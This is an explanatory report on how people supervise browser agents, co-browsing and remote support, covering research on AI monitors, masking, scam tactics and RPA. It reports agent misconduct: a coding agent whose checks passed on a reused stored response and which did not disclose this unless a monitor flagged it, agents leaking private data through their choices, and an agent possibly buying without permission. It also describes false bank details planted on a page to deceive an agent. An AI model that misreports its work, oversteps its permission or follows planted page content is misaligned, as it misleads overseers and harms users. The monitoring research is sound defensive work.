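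GSA's retired robots show the risk of logins that remain active after the work is done. Logins in ChatGPT's cloud browser can also remain active after a task ends. A clerk who used the agent for one invoice in March may not remember in April that it can still get into the accounting system. Ending the session with the task would be safer, at least for accounts that can move money, although the clerk would then have to sign in more often.

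Browser agents can also keep a history of their actions, which may include the pages visited, the clicks and typed text, screenshots, and the model's notes on why it chose a step. This is more than most RPA logs contain. If the agent wrote "two suppliers match, choosing the first" in its notes, the clerk would find the Harbour Print error at once. But the model generates the notes just as it generates the clicks, and they may leave out whatever led to the choice.

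Agent histories are also harder to review in bulk. The invoice script produces nearly the same nine lines for every invoice, so software can easily flag a run with ten lines or one that took three minutes. An agent may take a different route each time, and an unusual run may be fine, so someone has to understand what the agent did. Few people will read a record of several hundred steps to check one invoice.

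### Finding the choices that matter in a long record

One proposed solution is to have another AI model read the record and point out the choices that a person should check. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested how well models do this. Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, covers software engineering, where agents already produce very long records. It has three parts with 100 examples each:

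- In SpecGAP, the researchers deleted requirements from the description of a program. The model had to find behaviour in the code that the remaining description did not cover.
- In SilentSwap, they changed five behaviours in each program so that it no longer matched its description but still passed its existing tests. The model had to find the changes.
- In FeedbackTrace, they took real sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had done. The model received only the record from before the objection and had to identify the decision.

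SilentSwap most closely resembles the Harbour Print log, because all the usual signs of success are present but the result is wrong. In one example, a program that was supposed to give credit only for exact answers gave credit for answers with a similar meaning. It ran and passed its tests, but its scores no longer measured the same thing.

FeedbackTrace is the most realistic. In one example, the agent's cleanup method after a session risked deleting data the user wanted to keep. FeedbackTrace tested eight models, among them GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, and measured how often each cited at least one piece of evidence that human reviewers had approved as showing the decision. With the plain record, the best models did so in 55 percent of cases and the weakest in 34 percent.

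Longer records made the task harder. Sun and colleagues divided the sessions into three groups by length. On average, three models found relevant evidence in 66.7 percent of the shortest sessions and 42.2 percent of the longest. Supervisors would most like help with the long records, since people are least likely to read those themselves.

The researchers also developed the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph, a method that reorganises the record before the model reads it. Ordinary software divides the record into numbered pieces and groups them by what the user asked for, what the agent did and how it responded. It then sorts these groups by task, keeping them in their original order. In the paper's notation, the software turns the record *X* into a graph *G* = *F*(*X*) and presents the graph as a set of views *V* = *P*(*G*, *Q*), where *Q* is the user's requirements. The monitoring model *M*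 then produces its findings *Ŷ* = *M*(*Q*, *V*). With session records, only *M* is an AI model. The numbers on the pieces let a person trace each finding back to the original lines.

In FeedbackTrace, all eight models found the approved evidence more often with this method, at rates between 37 and 61 percent. Even the best model still missed it in about four cases out of ten. In the longest sessions, the average for the three models rose from 42.2 to 53 percent. Finding evidence more often did not always improve understanding, and one of the eight models did slightly worse with the method at describing the decision that needed checking.

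These results may not carry over directly to browser agents. Code is text that a model can search and software can test, while a browser agent's record may consist largely of screenshots. The scoring could also be too strict in places, because a model got no credit for citing different but valid evidence. On the other hand, every session in FeedbackTrace contained a decision that a user had objected to, whereas a monitor for ordinary invoices would have to find one bad choice among hundreds of good runs. If it raised too many false alarms, the clerk would soon ignore them.

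Sun and colleagues also built their method into OpenAI's coding agent Codex and tried it on five research tasks based on real problems. In one task, Codex's checks of a connection to an outside service had all passed, but the monitor found in the records that Codex had only reused a stored response and had never contacted the service. Codex then told the user that the connection was still unverified. Without the monitor, Codex did not disclose the main problem in any of the five tasks. These five selected cases illustrate the kind of help a supervisor could use, though they cannot establish how often the method would work.

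The monitor could find that mistake because the record contained the reused response. The Harbour Print log does not contain the search results, so the monitor could not have found the mistake there. A person or a model could notice that there were two suppliers only if the browser agent's history included the search results page, or at least the number of the supplier the agent chose.

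## How co-browsing mirrors a page, hides fields and grants control

A detailed record makes a browser agent easier to check, but it can also capture card numbers and passwords. Co-browsing vendors face the same conflict during a live session, because a representative needs to see enough of the customer's page to help but ideally should see no more than that.

### A session from start to finish

Suppose a customer can't get past the checkout page of an online furniture shop and phones for help.

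1. The customer clicks a help button on the shop's website, gets a code and reads it to the representative. In Google Cloud's *Use Screen Share*, the code has six digits, and the customer still has to allow access after the representative enters it.
2. A script that the shop has added to its pages copies the page's DOM (Document Object Model), the browser's internal outline of the text, fields and buttons. The representative's browser rebuilds the page from this copy, which Unblu's *Co-browsing* calls a "clone".
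3. When the customer types, scrolls or opens another page, the script sends the changes. The two people can also see each other's pointers. According to Genesys' *Pointer Mode and Write Mode*, a click by the representative makes a red circle appear around their pointer, which helps them show the customer the right field.
4. Either of them ends the session.

The copying works only on pages where the shop has installed the script. In the Genesys product, mirroring stops when the customer goes to another website and resumes when they return. This keeps the customer's webmail private, but the representative also can't see the bank page where the customer confirms a card payment.

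Screen sharing sends a video of the screen instead of copying the page. Oracle sells both methods and compares them in *Cobrowse Modes*. "Instant" mode copies the page, usually starts in under 10 seconds and covers only the company's own pages. "Advanced" mode shares the screen, including other websites and desktop programs, but the customer may have to accept a certificate or download a program first. A video of the whole screen can also show things unrelated to the call, such as an email notification.

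Screen sharing can allow single fields to be masked, as Oracle does in both of its modes, though Unblu claims that programs like Zoom or Teams offer no way to do this. Masking is probably simpler with a copied page, because the software already has the card field as a separate part of the page and doesn't have to locate it in a video.

### When the two pages differ

The representative's copy is not always complete. Zoom's *Limitations and support* lists content that its co-browsing software cannot synchronise, including video, some PDFs, some web components (custom-built page elements) and anything drawn on a canvas (an area of the page where code draws graphics). If the shop displays its credit agreement as one of these PDFs, the representative sees a gap where the customer sees the agreement, and may tell the customer to click "Accept" without knowing that there is a contract above the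 button.

The customer's and representative's views also differ in smaller ways. Zoom cannot show an open drop-down list, only the choice the customer makes from it, so a customer hesitating between two delivery dates seems to be doing nothing. Pages also rearrange to fit the screen, so a button on the right of the representative's screen may be at the bottom of the customer's phone screen.

A browser agent that works only from the page's structure would probably miss some of the same content, but one that works from screenshots would at least receive the picture of the contract.

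### Masking a payment form

*Preparing forms for cobrowsing*, from the small vendor Univerx, explains masking in unusual detail. The co-browsing script checks each field against a set of rules before it sends anything. If the card number is masked, the script never copies it, and it discards the typing events so that nobody can reconstruct the number from the keystrokes. The representative sees a row of dots instead, but can still see the label "Card number" and say which box to fill in. A shop can also block an element completely, which hides the label too.

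The number is therefore missing from the representative's copy, not just covered up on their screen. Genesys' *DOM Restrictions* makes the same claim and adds that masked data does not reach the company's co-browsing server. Genesys also masks every password field, and a shop cannot turn this off in its own list of restrictions.

The software still has to identify which fields are sensitive. Univerx detects many of them automatically, for example by a field type such as "password", a name containing "card", or a typed value of 12 to 19 digits. The last rule can catch a card number typed into the wrong field, but only once the value reaches 12 digits. If the script sends each digit as the customer types it, the first 11 could already be on the representative's screen.

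Automatic rules will not recognise a door code that a customer types into a free-text field such as "Delivery notes". Univerx advises companies to check every form before launch and mask these fields by hand.

### How masking failed on real websites

The best evidence on these failures comes from session replay, in which a website copies its visitors' pages and typing so that staff can watch the visit later. Session replay copies pages the same way co-browsing does, and one replay service also let staff watch visitors live. *No boundaries*, by Englehardt, Acar and Narayanan, found seven such services on 482 of the 50,000 most popular websites.

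In November 2017, researchers tested six of the services on their own pages. Two masked everything a visitor typed. The other four sent names, email addresses and social security numbers unmasked unless the website's staff had marked those fields. None of the six automatically masked text that the page displayed, so an address could be hidden while the customer typed it and then leak from the order summary on the next page.

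The researchers also checked about 50 popular sites by hand. A later paper, *No boundaries* (2020), describes several of the leaks:

- The clothing shop Bonobos sent full card details to the replay service FullStory, letter by letter. FullStory masked card fields that carried a certain label in the page's code, and these fields lacked it.
- The department store John Lewis had a "show password" button. To make it work, the page kept the password in two fields, one of them an ordinary text field, and the masking rule covered only the other.
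- The pharmacy chain Walgreens masked the answers to its identity questions but not the mouse movements, which would reveal the answer a customer had picked.

Walgreens masked fields extensively and had strong legal reasons to do so correctly. It still leaked customers' names and prescriptions because it hid the name on one page but not on an earlier one.

These leaks are old, and the companies fixed most of them or stopped using session replay. But *No boundaries* concludes that the underlying causes remained, since every change to a website can create a new unmarked field. The researchers recommended masking all typed input by default and then allowing only fields known to be safe. This would have prevented the Bonobos leak. If developers then forgot to allow a field the representative needed to read, the representative would notice and report it, whereas nobody on the call is likely to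 report a field that is wrongly visible.

Co-browsing lasts for one call and the customer has agreed to it, so in that respect it exposes less data than session replay. However, a representative who sees a card number by mistake can write it down immediately.

### The ladder of control

Seeing the page and operating it require separate permissions in most products. Oracle's *Cobrowse with a Customer* describes four levels.

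| Level | What the representative can do | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| View Only | See the customer's active window | Default in Advanced mode |
| View + Pointer | Also point at things with a labelled pointer; clicks do nothing | Default in Instant mode |
| View + True Pointer | Also move the customer's own pointer; clicks do nothing | Advanced mode only |
| Full Control | Also click, type and open the company's other pages | After the customer agrees to a separate request |

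The furniture shop's representative would normally start by pointing at the field with the error. If the customer still can't fix it, the representative can ask for full control, and the customer can refuse and stay on the line. Genesys has only two levels of access, pointing and writing, and the customer can switch the representative back to pointing at any time. While writing is on, both people can type and click, so they have to agree on who does what.

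Google Cloud asks the customer for permission again each time the level of access changes. A representative can control one browser tab or view whatever screen the customer opens, but switching to the wider view automatically ends remote control. Oracle's Advanced mode, by contrast, can extend full control to the customer's desktop, which raises the risks of remote support.

The representative requests a level of access, not permission for each action. If a customer allows full control so that the representative can correct a postcode, the representative can also change the order, unless the shop has restricted what they can click.

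### The final button stays with the customer

Genesys disables all Submit buttons for the representative by default, even after the customer has given them write access. The representative can fill in the whole delivery form, but only the customer can click "Place order". Genesys' *Co-browse sessions* explains that the representative sees a green box around each restricted button. Other vendors leave more of this setup to the company using their software. ScreenMeet's *Remote Control* (2022) shows developers how to disable a "Confirm Order" button for the representative, but they have to mark the button in the page's code.

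This division of labour is sensible because the representative knows the form and types quickly, while the customer will pay for the sofa. It resembles the maker-checker rule, with the customer as checker. Masking makes the customer's check more important, because only the customer can see the card number and tell whether it is right.

The default doesn't cover boxes that save a change as soon as someone ticks them, without a Submit button, so the shop would have to find and block those too. The customer may also click without reading, because they called for help with a confusing page and "now press the blue button" is an easy instruction to follow. The rule guarantees only that the order can't go through without the customer's click.

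Google applies a similar idea to auto browse, which lets its Gemini model operate Chrome. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, Gemini may ask the user to take over to finalise a payment, accept terms of service or create an account. But Google warns that Gemini might complete a purchase without permission. The Genesys restriction is more dependable because the software ignores the representative's click.

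### Page lists and recordings

Companies can also limit where co-browsing works. Unblu, which sells mainly to banks, allows it only on pages the bank has approved in advance. LogMeIn Rescue's *How to Manage Features and Tools Available to Agents and Customers* describes a similar list of approved pages, but a page that isn't on the list still appears if another page displays it in a frame. Many shops embed a payment company's card form this way, so leaving the payment company off the list may not hide the form. Univerx recommends blocking the part of the page that contains the frame.

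Some browser agents have comparable lists. 9to5Google reported that Chrome's agent checks a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banking and medical ones, and asks the user before opening one. Anthropic's business customers can restrict its browser extension, Claude in Chrome, to sites they approve.

Unblu's customers can record all their co-browsing sessions for audits or training. A recording could settle a dispute about whether the representative or the customer chose the more expensive sofa. It also preserves the contents of any field the shop forgot to mask. If that field is "Delivery notes", one representative sees the door code for a few minutes, but staff with access to the recordings could find it months later.

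### Experiments on browsing together

Most published claims about the benefits of co-browsing come from companies that sell it. Independent experiments have studied a related activity, two friends shopping online from different places.

Zhu, Benbasat and Jiang (2010), in *Let's Shop Online Together*, had pairs shop in a laboratory with either shared or separate navigation and either voice or text chat. The researchers counted "uncoupling" incidents, in which the partners lost coordination, for example because they were discussing different products without realising it. Shared navigation led to fewer incidents per product discussed, and the pairs needed fewer messages to resolve each one. Voice chat did not prevent incidents but probably helped pairs resolve them faster. For the furniture shop, this suggests that a phone call alone won't keep the customer and the representative coordinated.

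When two people share one browser, either can scroll away while the other is reading. Yue and Jiang (2013), in *Enhancing Shared Understanding in Collaborative Online Shopping*, compared sharing a browser with two alternatives. They put the students in 120 pairs of friends in separate rooms and asked each pair to book a hotel in Bali. Some pairs shared one browser. Others had a split screen, with their own page on one half and their partner's on the other. The rest browsed separately, with a link that showed where their partner was browsing and could take them there. In half of the pairs, both friends were choosing for themselves. In the other half, one was the buyer and the other only gave advice.

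To measure actual understanding, Yue and Jiang had each participant rank their own five favourite hotels and guess their partner's ranking. If the partner ranked a hotel at position *p* and the participant guessed position *g*, the participant scored 5 − |*p* − *g*| points for it. A guessed hotel that wasn't on the partner's list scored nothing. A perfect guess was worth 25 points, and naming the right five hotels in reverse order was worth 13.

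| Design | Mean score out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Split screen | 12.9 |
| One shared browser | 11.6 |
| Separate browsing with a link | 11.5 |

The split screen was significantly better than both alternatives, but only by about 1.4 points. Its advantage over the shared browser was significant for pairs with a buyer and an adviser (p = 0.003) but not for pairs who were choosing together.

The buyer and adviser are the closest match to a customer and a representative, so the result is a mild argument against tying both people to one view. It may not hold for support calls, because the students were friends comparing many hotels. A customer with a checkout problem needs help with a single page, and the representative has little reason to browse elsewhere. The experiment also did not require anyone to hide a field or ask for control.

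Yue and Jiang also asked participants how well they and their partner had understood each other. The correlation between these answers and the actual understanding scores was only 0.05. Participants who felt understood were more confident in their choice of hotel, but those who scored higher on understanding their partner were not.

That is a good reason to be careful with vendors' satisfaction figures. Zoom, for example, advertises co-browsing as a way to improve customer satisfaction ratings. These ratings may show that customers liked the call, but a customer can feel well helped without knowing what they have agreed to buy.

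### AI assistants join the session

In December 2025 the vendor Cobrowse launched a product that lets a company's AI assistant do the representative's job, as Fisher reported in *Solving AI's Blind Spot* (2025). The assistant receives the customer's view of the website or app, works out where they are stuck, and draws on their screen to show them what to do. If it can't solve the problem, it passes the session to a human representative.

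Cobrowse's *AI Virtual Agent Co-browse* describes limits on an AI assistant much like those on human agents. The company using the assistant decides which parts of the page it can access, and can hide everything by default. Cobrowse also provides audit logs and optional recordings of the assistant's sessions.

Cobrowse lists only viewing and drawing tools for the assistant, which puts it at about the level of Oracle's View + Pointer. A sales director told Fisher that the product allows AI to resolve issues "autonomously", but this appears to mean without a human representative, since the customer still does the clicking. An assistant limited in this way can't place an order by accident, but it can point at the wrong button, and a customer who has asked for help will probably press it.

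Cobrowse's *Visual Intelligence for AI Virtual Agents* promises more accurate answers, happier customers and fewer handovers to staff, but it gives no figures for the AI product, so these are marketing claims. When the AI hands over a session, the human representative gets its "complete context". If the shop has left a field unmasked, the field's contents may therefore reach both the company that runs the model and the representative.

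### Typing a password in front of a browser agent

Like a co-browsing customer, a user who types a password while a browser agent is working may be sharing a copy of the page with another party. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, Claude takes screenshots of the tabs it is working in, and anything visible in them becomes part of the conversation. A password usually appears as dots, but clicking "show password" could expose it in the next screenshot.

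Dots also give poor protection against software that reads the page's structure (the DOM), where the browser keeps the real text. *PrivWeb* (2025), which presents a privacy tool for users of browser agents, assumes that an agent can access both the displayed page and the DOM. It treats the agent as "honest-but-curious", meaning that the agent tries to do the user's task but may collect or pass on more information than it should, including login details.

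One of the two main ways AI companies have dealt with passwords is to take no screenshots while the user has control, as OpenAI promised in *Introducing Operator* (2025). Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* quotes OpenAI's reason, that "it's safer if it never sees it". This is simpler than masking and in one way stronger, because it covers the whole page and doesn't depend on anyone marking the right fields. The protection ends when the user hands back control, so a password still visible on the page could appear in the agent's next screenshot.

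The other way is to keep the user's typing away from the agent, as ChatGPT's cloud browser does with its sign-in form. According to OpenAI, a second model checks each sign-in request for signs of phishing before the user sees it. Users can also take over the cloud browser and type there, but OpenAI's guide limits its promise that the model can't see what they enter to the form, so the form is the safer place for a password.

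According to Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude*, 1Password can fill in a user's logins without giving Claude the password. The user approves each login with a fingerprint or similar check. After filling it in, 1Password checks that the page has not exposed the password, which should help with pages like the one at John Lewis. If the login fails, 1Password clears the fields before Claude continues. The product is in beta and handles logins and one-time codes but not card numbers, so it would not help with the furniture shop's payment form.

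All of these methods hide the password but leave the agent in the signed-in account, where it can read the customer's address and past orders. According to Notebookcheck, the cookie that keeps a browser signed in can be enough to enter an account without a password or second factor.

Co-browsing can protect signed-in pages better than browser agents can, because the company that runs the website also decides what to mask. A bank, for example, can hide the balance on its own page from its representatives. A browser agent visits thousands of sites whose owners have not marked any fields for it. Either the masking has to happen on the user's side, as in PrivWeb, or the user has to keep the agent away from certain accounts. Anthropic recommends using a separate browser profile that has no access to sensitive accounts.

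Telling the agent to keep something private is a much weaker safeguard. *AgentTell* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents carried out several tasks in one session after the user had asked them to withhold certain information. In one example, an agent read a list that recorded the user as minutes secretary of a trade union. It later had to register the user for an event and could select either the union or "Continue without an organization". Selecting the union would reveal the membership even if the agent never mentioned it. Agents that had read the private information picked the matching option in 90.3 percent of sessions.

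This is similar to the Walgreens leak, where mouse movements revealed an answer that the website had masked. Masking the union's list would prevent the leak here, but only if the agent doesn't need the list for its first task. If it does, the user could register for the event in a new session, where the agent hasn't read the list.

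## Remote support: permission to take control, and its abuse by fraudsters

A customer who grants control in remote support usually gives the representative access to the whole computer, including email, files and any account that is signed in. Far more therefore depends on the customer's decision to grant control than in co-browsing, where the company that runs the website can confine the representative to its own pages.

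### Permission in stages: Quick Assist

Suppose the clerk's accounting program won't print, and the clerk phones the company's IT desk. The representative suggests Quick Assist, Microsoft's program for viewing and controlling another person's computer. Microsoft's *Use Quick Assist to help users* describes the steps:

1. The representative signs in to Quick Assist, gets a code that works for a limited time, and reads it out to the clerk.
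2. The clerk opens Quick Assist and types in the code, which joins the two computers in one session.
3. A box asks the clerk for permission to share the screen. If the clerk selects "Allow", the representative can see the screen and draw on it but can't operate anything.
4. If pointing is not enough, the representative selects "Request control". A second box appears, and the clerk chooses "Allow" or "Deny".

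According to Microsoft's *Solve PC problems remotely using Quick Assist*, the clerk can select "Cancel control" to take back the mouse and keyboard or "Leave" to end the session. Summex's *Microsoft Quick Assist*, a short user guide, also shows a button that pauses screen sharing.

Quick Assist shows the clerk only the representative's first name and last initial. The representative needs a Microsoft account, but the clerk does not have to sign in, and the two do not have to belong to the same organisation. The code shows that the clerk has joined the session of the person on the phone, but it does not verify that person's identity.

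Once in control, the representative has the same rights on the computer as the clerk, except that the representative can't always answer the User Account Control prompts that Windows displays before a program makes certain changes that need administrator rights. When the clerk has to answer instead, the clerk gets another chance to refuse the change, but will probably ask the representative what to press. The representative can read the clerk's email or copy a folder of invoices without any prompt appearing.

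Quick Assist also keeps few records of a session. Microsoft creates no log on either computer and cannot see what anyone did. It records start and end times, errors and the features used, and keeps no data about the two people for more than three days. An investigator would have less evidence than the nine lines in the Harbour Print log.

### Criminals posing as IT support

Microsoft (2024) reported that a criminal group had been phoning people since mid-April of that year and persuading them to grant control of their computers through Quick Assist. The callers posed as IT support from Microsoft or the victim's own company. In some cases the group first caused a problem, then phoned and offered to fix it. Several of the attacks ended with ransomware, software that blocks access to an organisation's computers until the organisation pays.

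The victims entered a code, allowed screen sharing and allowed control, just as the clerk did with the real IT desk, so the criminals did not need to break into Quick Assist.

Fraudsters continued to abuse remote support in 2026. In September, Microsoft's *Impersonating IT support threat actors turn remote session into enterprise wide access* (2026) described criminals who pose as IT support and contact employees through Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat and calling program. Some victims granted control through Quick Assist, and others by accepting a similar request in Teams itself. At the end of October, *From help desk impersonation to AD CS abuse* (Patil, Birch and Tzhori, 2026) described an intrusion that also began with fake support staff on Teams and led to remote access.

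In these attacks, the stop button offered less protection than it seemed to, because the criminals used the session to install software that let them return later. A victim who became suspicious after a few minutes could end the session by pressing "Leave", but the software would still be there. Microsoft advises anyone who is suspicious to disconnect at once and report their suspicions to the company's IT staff, who can look for what the caller left behind.

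### Reported losses

The latest US figures come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Its "Tech/Customer Support" category covers support scams. The last column is the total loss divided by the number of complaints.

| Year | Complaints | Reported losses | Mean loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 37,560 | $925 million | $24,600 |
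| 2024 | 36,002 | $1.46 billion | $40,700 |
| 2025 | 47,794 | $2.13 billion | $44,700 |

Losses to support scams more than doubled in two years, while complaints rose by about a quarter. Only investment fraud and business email compromise (fraud through hacked or imitated business email) cost people more in 2025. People who gave an age under 60 lost about $712 million, a third of the total, although support scams have a reputation as a crime against the elderly.

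The figures are a poor guide to how much people lose when fraudsters control their computers remotely. The category covers all support scams, including those in which a caller talks someone into a bank transfer without touching their computer. It may also miss some losses, because a company that suffers a ransomware attack after a fake support call may report it as ransomware. The FBI put ransomware losses at only $32 million in 2025. It warns that this total is artificially low because some victims report no loss amount, and that it normally excludes lost business, wages and repairs.

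### Why watching and consenting did not protect the victims

The victims could see their own screens and agreed to every stage. Three things went wrong, and a company could fix any one of them without fixing the other two.

Victims of this fraud grant control because they believe the caller. An employee who thinks the IT desk is on the line has good reason to enter the code, share the screen and grant control, since those are the right responses to the real IT desk. Extra prompts therefore protect victims less than they would if each decision were independent. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 percent of victims would refuse at any given prompt. If their answers at three prompts were independent, only 34 percent would end up granting control. But if every answer depends on whether the victim believes the caller, the doubters refuse at the first prompt and the other 70 percent grant control.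 Citibank's three-person approval had the same weakness, because all three people approved on the basis of the same mistaken belief about the software.

They also could not understand what the caller was doing. A window full of typed commands looks much the same to most people whether a technician is repairing the computer or a criminal is taking it over. In the attacks Microsoft described in September 2026, the criminals installed software without any sign of it on the screen, so even an expert watching could have missed it.

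A single approval gave the caller control of nearly everything on the employee's computer. Quick Assist offers only viewing or full control, so an employee who wanted help with unwanted email could not grant control of the email program alone. The purpose the caller gave on the phone did not limit what they could do afterwards.

| Cause | What would help | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
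| The victim believed the caller | Proof of who is calling, or a call back to a known number | A genuine representative makes a mistake that the user does not recognise |
| The victim could not interpret the screen | A judge who can, such as security software or a second technician | The judge reacts after the caller has copied the files |
| One answer gave broad control | Viewing only, or control of a single program | The caller tells the victim what to click |

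A fraudster with permission only to view the screen could still read confidential files that the victim opens and guide the victim through a payment. Narrow permission restricts what the fraudster can do directly, but it does little to stop the victim from following the fraudster's instructions.

Verifying the caller's identity is probably the best first step against impostors, because most victims would have hung up if they had known who was calling. Verification would not protect a customer whose genuine representative is careless. That customer needs tighter limits on what the representative can control and someone competent to check the work.

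### Warnings and calling back

Microsoft was working on warnings for Quick Assist in 2024, and its *Cyber Signals Issue 9* (2025) reports that it had added them by April 2025. Windows users now see a message about support scams and must tick a box acknowledging the risk before they grant access. Microsoft calls this "security friction" and hopes it will make busy or distracted people pause.

That is plausible, but Microsoft has not said how many people stop at the message, or how many of those were talking to a criminal. The warning also gives the clerk no information about this particular caller, only that some callers are criminals, which the clerk may already know. An employee who gets genuine help every month sees the same message each time and may learn to tick the box without reading it.

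Teams labels contacts from outside the organisation, asks the employee to accept or block them, and can flag likely phishing. Microsoft says the criminals succeeded by persuading employees to override clearly presented warnings. This shows that a caller can talk someone past a warning, but not how often, because people who blocked the stranger never became part of an investigation. To find out, Microsoft could compare the share of sessions that people abandon at the warning with later fraud reports, or test several versions of the message.

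A better question for the clerk is who contacted whom. Microsoft advises people to allow a connection only if they contacted Microsoft or their own IT staff directly. The clerk knows whether they made the call, so they do not have to judge how convincing the caller sounds. The contact must be direct because some scams get the victim to call by displaying an alarming message with a support number. The number has to come from somewhere the scammer does not control, such as the company's own directory.

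Microsoft suggests that companies agree on phrases the IT desk can use to identify itself, and that employees check any unexpected offer of help through a known internal channel. An employee who hangs up and calls the IT desk cuts off contact with an impostor. No one seems to have published data on how well employees follow this advice under pressure.

### Sessions inside one organisation

A company can also avoid relying on employees to judge whether a caller is genuine. Microsoft sells a separate product, Remote Help, for support within an organisation. Both people must sign in with accounts from that organisation, so an outsider without one cannot start a session. Microsoft does not support sessions between two organisations.

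Remote Help also gives the employee more information about the representative. According to Microsoft's *Evaluate privacy, permission, and compliance considerations*, it shows the representative's name, company, verified domain and job title before the employee decides whether to allow screen sharing or full control. Unlike Quick Assist, it keeps detailed session logs for later review.

Administrators can also limit the representative's control by deciding who may only view a screen, who may request control and who may use administrator rights. Microsoft suggests that first-level support staff might get viewing rights only, and MSEndpointMgr's *Intune Remote Help* (2026) recommends viewing as the default. It also describes an "elevation" mode in which the representative answers the administrator prompts. This makes sense when the clerk has no administrator rights and could not judge the prompt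 anyway. But it takes a decision away from the clerk, so the company has to choose carefully which staff can use it.

Remote Help therefore addresses who the caller is and how much they can control. It does less to help the employee understand what is on the screen, although the logs let someone more expert examine a session afterwards. A criminal who has stolen an IT worker's account might also get through, and the employee would see that worker's real name and job title.

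The company must also buy a Remote Help licence for everyone who gives or receives help, and it cannot use the product to help people outside the organisation. Remote Help is therefore no use to a retired person at home who gets a call from someone claiming to be from Microsoft, or to the furniture shop's customer.

### Removing the tool

Even at a company that uses Remote Help, a criminal can ask the clerk to open Quick Assist, which comes with Windows 11. Microsoft therefore advises organisations that do not need Quick Assist to block or uninstall it. But both tools depend on the same Microsoft web address, so blocking that address to stop Quick Assist also disrupts Remote Help. A company that wants to keep Remote Help has to uninstall Quick Assist from each computer instead.

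Removing one remote-support program does not prevent this kind of fraud, since the criminals in the September 2026 account could also use the control request in Teams. Microsoft recommends that companies decide which remote-support programs may run, and limit outside contact in Teams to domains they trust. Limiting contact would be a minor inconvenience for a company whose staff rarely talk to outsiders on Teams, but a much greater one for a sales department.

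Microsoft has published no comparison of attacks before and after companies took these steps. The case for them is still stronger than the case for warnings, because they work even when the employee believes the caller. A useful study would count successful attacks through every remote-support program, not just the one the company removed, because attackers may switch from Quick Assist to Teams.

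### Blocking suspicious connections

Home users mostly depend on Microsoft to recognise fraudsters. In April 2025 Microsoft reported that it was blocking an average of 4,415 suspicious Quick Assist connection attempts a day, about 5.46 percent of attempts worldwide. It looks for signs such as unverified connections or links to known criminals, and automatically ends a session if it detects a likely scam.

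The two figures imply about 80,900 attempts a day in total. They do not show how well the detection works. The number blocked is *N* × [*s* × *d* + (1 − *s*) × *f*], where *N* is the number of attempts, *s* the share that are fraudulent, *d* the share of fraudulent attempts that Microsoft blocks, and *f* the share of honest attempts that it blocks by mistake. Microsoft has published enough to work out *N*, but not *s*, *d* or *f*. Three invented cases all produce 4,415 blocks a day:

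| Fraudulent share of attempts (*s*) | Fraudulent attempts blocked | Fraudulent attempts missed | Honest attempts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 4,415 | about 440 | 0 |
| 20% | 4,415 | about 11,800 | 0 |
| 2% | about 1,460 | about 160 | about 2,960 |

Detection is excellent in the first case but misses almost three quarters of the fraud in the second. In the third, it catches 90 percent of the fraud, but two out of three people it blocks are honest. Microsoft could narrow down which case applies by checking a sample of blocked attempts and tracing fraud reports back to sessions that weren't blocked.

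The 2025 rise in losses reported to the FBI does not show whether the blocking worked either. Support scammers use many remote-access programs, and some use none. Losses might have been higher without the blocking.

### How far this applies to browser agents

A browser agent is normally not an impostor, because the user chose it, knows which company supplies it and can usually open it from a familiar place. If somebody published a fake agent, the remedies for false callers would apply almost unchanged. The other two causes of remote support fraud, limited understanding and broad permission, carry over more directly. A user who does not understand a tax form cannot judge the agent's entries on it, even when the agent asks for approval. Broad permission is common because an agent working in a signed-in account can often do whatever the user can do there.

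A fraudster can still deceive the clerk through a web page that the agent reads. Suppose the clerk asks the agent to pay a supplier, and the fraudster has put a false notice of new bank details on the page. The clerk then sees the prompt, "The supplier has changed its bank. Pay the new account?" The fraudster never speaks to the clerk. The false claim comes from a program the clerk trusts, in its usual wording, without the odd web address or clumsy layout that might have exposed it. Experiments with deceptive pages can measure how often people catch this.

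The clerk can guard against this in the same way as against false callers, by ringing the supplier on a number from an old invoice. The agent's software could prompt the call by showing where the new account number came from and that it differs from the one in the company's records. A warning that "web pages may contain false information" would probably help as little as a general warning about scams.

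Some of the protections fail completely for browser agents. Advice to accept only help you asked for works against unsolicited callers, but the user asks for almost everything a browser agent does, including the task in which it meets the false notice. Restricting sessions to known accounts doesn't help either, because the agent is already the right program in the right account. Microsoft can look for signs that a criminal is on the other end of a connection, but a deceived agent's connection looks normal, so the software has to examine the page or the proposed payment instead.

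Support scams may also make supervision look less effective than it is in ordinary use. Each victim faced a person who wanted to steal from them and could answer their doubts as they arose. An agent that misreads an invoice isn't trying to steal, and the clerk may notice its mistake, such as an amount ten times too high. Fraud losses therefore can't tell us how many bad actions people approve when their agent is simply wrong.

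The supplier of an agent can also restrict it in advance, which nobody can do with a criminal. Ordinary code can compare the bank account on every payment with the company's records and block the payment if the account number does not match, even if the clerk completely believes the false notice.

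## What people notice when they supervise automated screen work

Interviews with RPA staff and experiments with AI agents suggest that honest mistakes, such as the payment to the wrong Harbour Print, are hard to catch when they look plausible, though they should be easier to catch than a fraudster's deceptions.

### What interviews with RPA staff found

Eulerich, Waddoups and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Robotic Process Automation (RPA)*, interviewed professionals from various companies and identified five problems with RPA in accounting. (Alexiou's article has almost the same title but is a separate work.) Companies often use robots as a quick fix for a bad system instead of repairing it, and they underestimate what robots cost. Robots can create security risks when staff set them up without enough oversight, and companies struggle to balance central control against departments'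 freedom to experiment. The fifth problem is a loss of process knowledge. According to the American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper*, employees who rely on robots may forget how to do the task by hand.

Mirispelakotuwa's *Unveiling Dynamics Between Robotic Process Automation and Process Knowledge Loss* defines process knowledge loss as losing the knowledge that employees need to do a task on their own when the automation is unavailable. If an update to the accounting program stops a robot that has entered invoices for two years, the clerk has to enter them by hand and may not remember which tax code goes with which supplier. The loss also matters while the robot is working, because a clerk who has forgotten the right tax code can't tell that the robot has entered the wrong one.

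Interviews are a good way to discover such a problem, but they can't show how common it is or how quickly it develops. To measure those, a researcher would have to test employees on the manual task before a robot takes it over and again some months later.

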